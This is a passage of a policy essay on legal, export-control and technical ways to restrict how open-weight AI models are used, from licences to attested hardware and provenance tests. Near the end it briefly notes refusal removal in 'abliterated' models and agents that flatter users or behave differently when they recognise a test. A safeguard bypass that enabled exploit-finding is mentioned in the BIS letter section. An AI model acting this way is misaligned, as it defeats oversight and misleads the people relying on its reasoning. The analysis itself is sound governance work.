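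Jewitt and colleagues then took the few models with complete paperwork and checked whether applications using them had kept the copyright notice. In 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%) they had. This figure may exaggerate rule-breaking, because the study identified applications by searching for code that loads a named model, and such code can fetch the model from Hugging Face each time it runs. An application that contains no copy of the weights may not have to include a notice. But its users still won't learn the model's terms from it, which matters for deciding whether they agreed to them.

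The audit didn't cover licences with use restrictions, so it can't show how often a ban on military use gets dropped. Llama's users may be more careful, since Meta makes them accept its terms. But people drop even permissive notices, which take almost no effort to keep, so longer and less welcome terms are unlikely to be kept much more often. Researchers also can't easily trace most models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), another study of licences in AI supply chains, could include only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training data.

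Jewitt and colleagues regard the missing licence texts mainly as a danger to users, who may be infringing copyright without knowing it. They point to Jacobsen's model-railway case and to a 2024 French appeals court ruling that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching an open-source licence. Both cases were about conventional software. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the risk shifts towards developers, who lose their best evidence that anyone accepted the terms.

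Some developers publish a use policy that their own licence undermines. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy mentioned in their documentation, and 61.4% used permissive open-source licences. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but neither the model descriptions nor the licences refer to it.

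Chae and colleagues argue that a policy of this kind is incompatible with a licence like Apache 2.0. That licence grants broad rights to use the material, sets out all the conditions for redistributing it, and doesn't require anyone's acceptance. They conclude that the licence leaves no room for a separate list of banned uses and will often override one. This seems right for a policy that is only posted on a website, but not for a separate contract that a customer has signed. Rewriting the open-source licence to add the bans isn't an option, because the accepted definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of activity, including the military.

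### OpenMDW, a licence written for uncertain rights

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source projects, has designed a licence to account for doubt about whether copyright covers model weights. Michael Dolan, who runs its legal programmes, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file is "basically data at that point" and contains no copyrightable works. A company's lawyers may therefore be unsure what rights they get from a software licence applied to a model.

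The Linux Foundation (2026) announced version 1.1 of the licence, OpenMDW, in May. It gives permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, so the recipient doesn't need to know which of them applies. Anyone who distributes the model must keep the licence text and the notices, but the licence doesn't limit what people do with the model's outputs. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted the licence in August to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, and listed 19 models that the chip company NVIDIA had released under it. NVIDIA had previously written its own licence terms.

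The main dispute over OpenMDW has been about a clause that ends all the user's rights if they file a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, except in response to another lawsuit. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that this may upset programmers who believe AI companies improperly trained models on their code. Fontana sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0.

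OpenMDW doesn't help a supplier who wants to limit use, since it lets people deal in the model "without restriction". Its method of listing four kinds of rights wouldn't work for a restrictive licence either. A permission covering all four reassures the user even if three of them turn out not to exist, but a supplier who wants to forbid something needs at least one of those rights to exist, or a contract with the user.

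### Who has gone to court

In the final version of their article, published in 2025, Henderson and Lemley still reported that no developer had sought damages or an injunction over its terms of use. Meta had come closest to legal action in March 2023, after its first Llama model leaked. It sent copyright takedown notices to remove unofficial copies, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. The notices targeted copying rather than any forbidden use, and they didn't lead to a ruling on whether Meta owned the weights.

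Weak legal grounds are one explanation for this record. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies have reasons not to test their terms in court. The companies collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it, so a developer that won a case about its own terms would strengthen those websites' terms too. A loss would encourage other courts to extend preemption.

Public authorities have been more willing to sue. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The city relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so its case didn't depend on who owned the weights or what any licence said.

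### Statutes in place of private terms

Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to ban harmful uses of AI and courts to develop the law on compensation for harm, with much less reliance on terms that companies write. A statute binds even people who never saw a licence. Voters and their representatives can debate what it should say, whereas a developer will probably enforce terms that protect its business before terms that protect anyone else.

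People who hold this view also think that broad private terms cause some harm. Llama 3.2's licence banned the removal of safety measures without an exception for researchers who test them, so it may deter honest researchers while doing little to stop people with bad intentions. A general ban on medical uses could also keep a helpful tool from patients.

Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a private term might be the only legal way to forbid using a model to produce some hate speech and disinformation, because the US constitution protects it from government bans. They also accept that cautious companies may obey a doubtful licence, as Contractor and colleagues expected, and cite research showing that people feel bound even by contracts that courts wouldn't enforce.

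Chae and colleagues would keep private licences but write them specifically for open-weight models, with standardised use policies built in. These licences would end the contradiction between a permissive licence and a restrictive policy, and would make it easier to show that users knew the terms. They wouldn't create copyright in the weights, so they would still depend on contract law.

Statutes are also hard to rely on once weights leave the country. California can punish a website operator in San Francisco for how he uses a model, but it has little power over a foreign navy. The navy's own country has that power, but its legislature is unlikely to outlaw a military use that its government wants.

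## The view that the exporting government should enforce the limits

Under export-control law, a government claims authority over a product even after it has gone abroad. Supporters of this view would rely on that law to limit how foreigners use model weights. The exporting government would set the limits and punish people who break them. It wouldn't need copyright in the weights or proof that a foreign user had accepted anyone's terms.

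Laws on medicines work in a similar way. If a patient gives leftover prescription painkillers to a neighbour, both may have committed an offence, even though the neighbour never promised the doctor anything. But the doctor can't sue the neighbour. Only the authorities can act, and they may decide other cases are more important.

### How export law reaches a holder abroad

The main American export rules for commercial products are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. An item that starts out in the United States generally stays under these regulations wherever it goes, so they also cover re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use inside one foreign country).

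The rule on in-country transfers closely fits the earlier example of the shipping company. When the company gives its country's navy a copy of the route-planning model, the file stays in the country but gets a new user and a new purpose. If that transfer needed an export licence and the company didn't have one, the company would be breaking American law.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the user and the use. Some items are on a control list, which gives a technical description of each item and the countries for which exporters need permission. Unlisted items can still need a licence under "catch-all" controls. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that these controls normally cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, as well as military uses in countries under a United Nations arms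 embargo. They are much narrower than Llama's policy, which bans all military use. For example, they would usually not stop the navy of a country under no embargo from using an unlisted item.

The United States goes further. One of its rules covers military-intelligence uses in several countries, including China and Russia. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs permission. The United States also claims authority over some products made entirely abroad, if the manufacturer used American technology or equipment.

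People who hold an item can be liable too. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, store or use an item if they know that somebody has broken the export regulations in connection with it. In May 2025 BIS published guidance on how this rule applies to advanced Chinese chips, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned that companies using certain Huawei Ascend chips risk fines, prison or the loss of their export privileges. A company in Malaysia that buys such a chip from a Chinese seller is at risk even though it has promised the US government nothing. The same reasoning would apply to someone who knowingly runs illegally exported weights, though it may be hard to make a foreign user pay a penalty.

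The exporting government can use export law to enforce limits only if the weights are subject to the regulations, which generally exclude published software and technology. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download, which is the most common way weights cross borders, therefore takes them outside the regulations, including the catch-all controls.

### The 2025 control on model weights

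In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States added model weights to its export control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why BIS chose weights rather than other parts of a model. Architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas producing the weights of a leading model takes a large cluster of advanced chips.

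The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to do that many. Only the largest developers were training on that scale.

Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, including close allies. BIS argued that weights could be stolen even from a trustworthy recipient in a well-run country, and then "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The rule made exceptions for companies based in 18 countries and territories that BIS considered low-risk, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Elsewhere, it would have allowed the most advanced American weights to be stored only under strict security conditions.

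BIS excluded published weights from the control, along with closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Each strong public release would therefore have reduced the range of closed models covered. BIS also added no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, because the strategy focused on where the weights were physically located.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended to some weights that had never been in the United States. Under one provision, foreign-made weights could fall under American law if a plant outside the country had produced them. The rule in effect treated a data centre full of chips made with American technology as the plant and the weights as its product.

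The 2025 control would have governed who could hold the weights and how securely, but it would have put much less restriction on what an approved holder did with them. A hospital group in an approved country could have used them for nearly anything that the existing end-use rules allowed. This approach makes sense if the main fear is theft by a rival state, but it is less useful for stopping a legitimate recipient from using a model to choose targets.

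The control never operated in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". An agency can't repeal a regulation with a press release, so the rule remained legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, confirmed this a year later, and Commerce told GAO that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Some accounts, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, nonetheless treat the announcement as the end of the rule.

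For about eighteen months, a developer sending the weights of a leading closed model abroad could legally need an export licence, but the agency responsible for punishing violations had told its staff not to punish them. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, but Commerce continued as before.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective November 19, 2026, formally repealed both entry 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights. The United States therefore no longer has a control written specifically for the weights of advanced general-purpose models, though it still has the end-use rules and the power to write letters.

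### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

BIS had already used that power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was nearly the opposite of the 2025 approach, which restricted the weights but not access over the internet.

Mayer Brown cites public reports that the order came after an American company told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Someone using it could find unknown security holes in software and produce working code to exploit them. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter on June 12, and Bloomberg made it public four days later.

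The letter's legal grounds were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the rule on military-intelligence uses. That rule was an odd fit because it concerns particular countries, while the letter required permission for nearly every foreign national, including Canadian programmers as well as Russian intelligence officers. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

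There was also some doubt about what the letter controlled. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint for a controlled engine is an example. The letter named the two models but didn't identify any item they were needed for.

The bigger problem was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software wasn't an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

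Harvard Law Review also argues that answering a user's question doesn't "release" the technology behind Fable 5, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if it releases the technology. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release.

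Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model's answers may be worth almost as much as the weights if a foreign company can train a copy on those answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version a computer runs, and that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country don't cover that version. This seems right as a reading of the regulations, but it is less convincing as a description of the risk, since American officials were accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models three months later.

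Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers could count as technology if they helped someone build a controlled item. Instructions for making a controlled missile part might qualify. That theory would support limits on particular answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

The case for government control is much stronger when a supplier hands over the weights themselves. The essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release, and quotes Rozenshtein's description of them as "the actual technology item itself". But the letter would have worked less well if a foreign shipping company had already held the weights, because Anthropic could not have switched off access and BIS would have needed the foreign company's cooperation.

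### How the controls ended, and what happened to the lawsuit

The government soon relaxed its order. In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, but gave no details. Mayer Brown adds that the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved partners.

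Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that on June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. Fortune (2026) quotes his explanation that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The controls had also unsettled allied governments while they were in force.

By then Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, had sued. It built its product with Fable 5, and some of its programmers were in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock,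 also worried that the government could later do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

Legion hadn't received the letter itself, and Anthropic didn't join the case. But Legion could point to its loss of Fable 5, and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its claim to a contractual right to use the model. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that the models were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

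No court ruled on these arguments. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. BIS could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, and the same arguments would still be unresolved.

### How chip rules still restrict weights

The United States has dropped its direct control on weights but still restricts some of them through the chips used to produce them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip, and other chips up to a set performance limit, to buyers in China and Macau. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse such sales, but they now consider each application on its merits if the exporter certifies a long list of facts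 and promises.

One of these promises covers weights and applies when the buyer rents out computing power to other companies. The exporter must verify that the buyer and its customers won't transfer weights trained on the chips to end users the application didn't disclose, or transfer them without permission from BIS. The buyer and its customers also mustn't give military users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

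These are use restrictions on weights that may have no other connection with the United States. A Chinese company could write the code, collect the data and train the model in Shanghai, and still need American permission to share the result because of the chips it rented. Read literally, the promise would even seem to stop the company from posting the weights for anyone to download, since it can't disclose every downloader's name in advance. But the promise has a large gap, because it doesn't cover a company that buys the chips and trains only its own models on them.

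Enforcement depends on a chain of promises. The customer deals with the data centre, the data centre deals with the exporter, and the exporter certifies the facts to BIS. The exporter may not know if the customer breaks the rule. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it can't simply send inspectors into a data centre in Shanghai. Its most practical threat is to refuse the next shipment, since a data centre needs more chips to grow. Most developers have a weaker threat, because someone who already has a copy of the weights doesn't need another.

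The November 2026 rule probably left the certification in place. The rule amended the same part of the regulations, but Holland & Knight's summary of its significant changes doesn't mention the certification.

The November rule also began requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. That amount equals the power of roughly 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule. The purpose is to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls by renting computers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

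Holland & Knight notes that, according to the rule's introduction, the requirement can apply even when the data centre's customer isn't Chinese, if the exporter has reason to know that the customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. For example, if a start-up in Singapore trains a model in a Malaysian data centre and sells it to a firm in Shenzhen, the data centre's next order of chips could need an export licence.

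The rule also makes violations easier to prove. Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't tell them enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, so it doesn't have to discover what happened inside the building. A rule on exported weights could use the same presumption. This would probably deter exporters from supplying secretive customers, such as defence ministries, and the rule's supporters may want that effect.

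But these rules apply only when chips are exported. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sends the weights to a customer in Brazil has exported no chips, so neither the H200 promise nor the new limit on data centres covers the transfer.

### China's end-user undertakings

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires the end user of a controlled item to undertake not to change its use or pass it to anyone else without permission from the Chinese authorities. The exporter must submit documents about the end user and the intended use, issued by the end user or by a government agency in the end user's country. An exporter or importer who learns of a change in the end user or the use must report it immediately. If a foreign recipient breaks its undertaking, the authorities can put it on a list that cuts it off from further supplies.

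This arrangement would suit model weights well. If the shipping company had received controlled Chinese weights for planning routes and given them to the navy, it would have broken its own undertaking. The Chinese government could act on that breach without relying on the developer's contract. The navy would have given no undertaking, but China also claims the power under the law to hold foreign organisations and individuals responsible for violations.

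In October 2026 China's commerce ministry moved to control more AI exports, through measures including its Announcement 48. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public and offers a simpler procedure for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

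The draft resembles the American rule of January 2025 more than the letter of June 2026, because it applies to the model rather than to conversations with it. The end-user undertakings may not apply to everything on the list, because China also regulates technology exports under separate trade rules. The exemption for public technology would leave China, like the United States, with little control over the open-weight models its companies have already released.

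### Why transfers of weights are hard to police

Customs officers can find a missile part by opening a container, but they will not see model weights that a developer sends abroad over an ordinary internet connection. SIPRI calls this an intangible transfer and considers it much less visible to the authorities. Investigators have to look for evidence afterwards, for example through specialised audits that use digital forensics to examine a company's computers. These audits are far easier to carry out at the exporter's offices than at the recipient's, which are in another country.

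The system therefore relies heavily on exporters to police themselves. Brockmann points out that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. For example, a university researcher who shares a model with a former colleague abroad may think of it as helping a friend.

Even careful exporters can struggle to work out which rules apply. Under most control lists, software is covered if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item, and technology is covered if the item needs it to reach a controlled level of performance. Brockmann thinks these tests work best for models built for a military purpose. An arms company that labels thousands of radar images to train a missile's guidance system leaves plenty of evidence of the model's purpose. A general-purpose language model can plan both shipping routes and naval operations without having been specially designed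 for either.

Entry 4E091 avoided this difficulty because it was based on the number of training operations rather than the model's purpose. That made the rule easier to apply, but it would have missed a small model carefully trained for targeting and could have covered a huge model that was mainly good at writing poetry.

Governments also have only limited agreement on which uses of AI to forbid. States have treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so officials know when to refuse an export for those purposes. Brockmann finds no comparable agreement on which military uses of AI are unacceptable. He recommends that governments specify which end uses should trigger controls, perhaps starting with fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations. Those changes would give investigators a clearer rule to enforce, but they wouldn't make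 the transfers easier to detect.

### The government decides whether to act

The main weakness of this view is that a government can choose not to enforce its own limits. GAO describes Commerce as solely responsible for enforcing the American export rules and investigating violations. When Commerce decided in May 2025 not to enforce the control on weights, nobody else could enforce it.

An exporting government can also have diplomatic and financial reasons not to enforce the limits, just as Meta had commercial reasons not to enforce its licence. President Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes his explanation that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Those may be good reasons to allow the sales, but they don't give the government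 a reason to investigate a valued customer closely.

The rules can also change without much public discussion, because the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS issue them without the usual notice and public comment. Some limits may not be public at all, and a recipient can hardly be expected to follow limits it isn't allowed to read. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration still hadn't published its framework for advanced models. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

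A developer that learns about the navy's copy can report it to BIS and stop supplying the shipping company. It can't bring a case under the export rules itself, but it can sue the shipping company under any contract between them. It may hesitate to report the copy, because investigators will want to know what it checked before it sent the weights.

Someone injured by the navy's use of the model has even less recourse. They can also send BIS a tip, but the Act gives them no right to sue violators, and any fine goes to the government. They can't easily make BIS act, either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the US Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

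The Export Control Reform Act makes a challenge harder by excluding BIS's decisions from the ordinary procedure for judicial review. Legion tried to avoid this exclusion by arguing that BIS had exceeded its powers. Legion at least had an order to challenge and a product that had stopped working, whereas a person harmed by BIS's failure to act would have no order to challenge.

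## The view that suppliers need technical control as well as legal rights

Neither a developer nor BIS can act on a breach until somebody tells them about it. Even if they learn of the navy's copy, the navy can keep running the model while they object in writing. Supporters of technical control conclude that a right to complain is of little use if the supplier can neither see a breach nor stop it, so they want suppliers to build some control into the delivery.

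Arms control gives this argument some support. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five international security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that ways of checking compliance were essential. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed such weapons anyway, until defectors exposed the programme.

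### Hosting, and Microsoft's Israeli customer

The simplest way for a supplier to keep control is to host the model, which lets it monitor use or close the account. The recipient then has to trust another company with its data and accept that the service could end.

In September 2025, Microsoft used its power as a cloud host against a foreign military. The Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). By July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

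Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli defence ministry once. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. It added that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers.

After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which found evidence supporting parts of the story. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on September 25 that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, explains that the reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the customer's files because Microsoft had promised to respect its customers' privacy. Smith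 also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access.

Microsoft saw much less than a host technically could, because it had promised not to look at what the ministry was storing. It knew roughly how much storage and AI the ministry was using. A supplier of AI models could reserve the right to read every request, but an intelligence agency probably wouldn't sign that contract. Suppliers also can't always rely on local staff to notice misuse. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the inquiry also examined whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military.

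The surveillance may have continued after Microsoft ended the service. The Guardian later reported, in an article excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that the cut-off had done no operational damage, though they had an obvious reason to say so.

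According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company is tightening its checks before it signs national-security contracts and now lets employees report concerns about misuse anonymously. These changes should help Microsoft discover misuse sooner, but they still depend on somebody knowing what the customer is doing.

The case is nevertheless good evidence for technical control. Seven weeks after a newspaper article, Microsoft disabled some of the services that a foreign intelligence unit was using, without going to court. It still supplies the defence ministry with other software, cloud and AI services. If Microsoft had delivered model weights to the unit's own servers, it could only have asked the unit to stop using them.

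### Encrypted weights and attested hardware

A supplier can also encrypt the weights before sending them abroad, so the recipient needs a key to use them. The supplier releases the key only to attested hardware, which is a processor that can prove remotely what it is and what software it is running.

During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret number into the processor in a form that nobody should be able to read out. When the recipient starts the machine, the processor loads the software that runs the model into a sealed area of memory. It then computes a short code from that software. Changing even one line of the software would change the code. The processor signs the code with the secret number, and the recipient forwards the result to the supplier.

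The supplier checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and the code against the software it approved. If both match, it sends the key in a form that only the sealed area can open, and the processor unlocks the weights there. The recipient can then use the model, sell its output or switch it off, but can't copy the weights out.

This would restore much of the control that suppliers lose on delivery. The shipping company couldn't give the navy a working copy, because the key wouldn't work on the navy's machines. The company also couldn't retrain the model to remove its refusals unless the approved software allowed that. The software could block some requests or keep a log for auditors, and the company's data would stay in its own building. A hospital group might much prefer this to sending patient records to a foreign host.

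Confidential computing requires the recipient to buy suitable processors and run software it can't change. Both sides also have to trust the chipmaker. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights recommended the technique as a protection against theft. A dishonest recipient is harder to stop than most thieves because it owns the machine and can spend months examining it. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware protections, and a single successful attack would produce an unlocked copy that the supplier could never lock again.

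Attestation also proves only which software is running. An approved route planner will plan routes for landing craft as well as container ships, unless the request reveals the purpose.

### Permissions that lapse

With an ordinary licence, a recipient can keep using a model until somebody stops it. If the permission has to be renewed, the recipient loses the use of the model unless the supplier agrees to extend it. Some prepaid electricity meters work similarly. The household buys a code and types it in, and the power stays on until the credit runs out, so the electricity company doesn't have to send anyone to disconnect a customer who stops paying.

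For a model, the supplier would issue a digitally signed message that names one processor and sets a limit, such as ninety days or a certain amount of computation. The processor would check the signature and run the model until it reached the limit. Before then, the recipient would ask for a new message. The supplier could first demand an audit, the machine's logs or a fresh end-use assurance, and could refuse to send the message if it wasn't satisfied. Someone could carry the message to the machine on a memory stick, so the machine would never have to connect to the internet, which matters to a defence ministry.

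Permission that expires has an advantage over inspections because a recipient can't stop cooperating and keep the benefit. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and then suspended its participation in 2023. Russia still had its missiles, whereas a recipient who stopped sending audit reports would lose the model when the current permission ran out.

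The processor needs a clock or counter that its owner can't turn back. The weights must also stay encrypted, because anyone with an unencrypted copy could run it on an ordinary processor that doesn't require permission. A chipmaker could instead make the processor require permission to run at all, whatever the model, but then a dispute over one model would shut down everything else on the machine.

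Choosing how long each permission should last is also hard. If permissions last a day, a technical fault at the supplier's office could stop a hospital's system, while a dishonest recipient with a one-year permission could keep misusing the model for nearly a year after the supplier finds out.

### Models that refuse to breach a treaty

Hardware controls determine where a model runs and for how long. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, instead proposes blocking particular acts by AI agents, which are systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. States would agree on a treaty and deploy agents that follow their users' instructions except where doing so would breach the treaty. The article discusses agents that states deploy themselves, but a supplying state could make the same design a condition of supplying weights.

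In the version the article explains most fully, the agent writes out its legal reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes an action. It looks for possible treaty problems, finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible ways to read it. If the text is unclear, the agent may turn to other international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, the agent refuses and looks for another way to do the task.

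Suppose a treaty bans using a supplied model to choose military targets. A naval officer asks an agent running on the model to list the ships in a strait by how soon each could reach port. The list could be for managing traffic or preparing an attack. The agent has to determine which from the request and any other information it has, and the officer controls most of that information.

The main advantage is that the supplier doesn't have to detect a breach, because the agent should refuse before it happens. The article argues that states could then accept less intrusive monitoring. Intrusive monitoring has often been an obstacle to arms control. The recipient also gets some protection, because the agent follows a text that the recipient helped to negotiate, even if the supplier's wishes later change.

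Current models show some skill at international law. The article cites an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup moot court, a student competition in international law. The scores ranged from average to nearly perfect, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

It is harder to tell whether an agent is reasoning honestly. Training often makes models agree with their users, so an agent might choose a strained reading of the treaty, or assume unlikely facts, to suit the government it works for. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify a rule of customary international law without having used that method themselves. The treaty parties could test an agent until they were satisfied with its answers, but some models behave differently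 when they recognise a test.

Someone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals, as the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show. The article acknowledges that the parties would have to verify that each other's agents were still running with the treaty built in, and that a state could avoid the treaty by giving the forbidden task to agents in a department it doesn't cover. Attested hardware could help with verification. Without such hardware, treaty-following seems most useful between states that intend to keep their promises and mainly worry about what their own AI systems might do.

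### How to test where a model came from

A supplier without technical control needs evidence that the recipient's system contains its model and that somebody used the model for a forbidden purpose. Researchers have made much more progress on showing the first than the second.

One way to recognise a copied model is to plant a fingerprint in the original. A developer can train the model to give a strange answer to a secret question, and later put that question to a suspect model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, point out that the developer has to do this before release and may make the model slightly worse. Ordinary customisation can also weaken the fingerprint.

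Their own test needs no preparation, because a fine-tuned model's outputs usually still resemble those of its parent. The tester gives both models the same short, random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and counts how often they produce the same next token. Suppose a suspect model gives the same token as Llama on 45% of 3,000 prompts. This proves little by itself, since unrelated models also match quite often, so the tester runs the same comparison between the suspect and control models that are not its ancestors.

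If the most similar control model agrees with the suspect on 30% of the prompts, the gap is 15 percentage points. With 3,000 prompts, luck would typically produce a gap of only about 1.25 points, so it is not a plausible explanation. The tester repeats the comparison for every control model, with thresholds made stricter to account for the number of comparisons, so that the overall chance of a false alarm from luck stays at 5% or less.

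Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80–90% of the real parent-child relationships, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. A developer who relied on these results would therefore make five to ten false accusations in every hundred. The test did better, with almost no false positives, when the investigator already suspected a particular parent, as a supplier usually would.

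Most of the remaining errors have systematic causes. For example, two medical models may resemble each other because their developers trained them on similar material. Testing with more prompts found more of the real relationships but also led to more false accusations, because the test began to detect these weaker resemblances. Results also depend heavily on the choice of control models. When the researchers used only four, chosen at random, the share of correct accusations fell to 55% for one group of models and below 10% for a more varied group.

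The largest model in the study had four billion parameters, compared with 816 billion in Meta's open-weight version of Muse Spark. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model's origin, and they accept that deliberate disguise could defeat the test. A military user that wanted to hide its use of a model would have good reason to try this.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for offering no provable limit on their errors, and covers models that may have several ancestors. Its method lists a model's likely relatives. The investigator chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and the list is guaranteed to include every true relative with at least that probability. In experiments, the lists stayed short and left out unrelated models. But a list that meets the guarantee can still include an unrelated model,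 so a court would probably want further evidence before relying on it.

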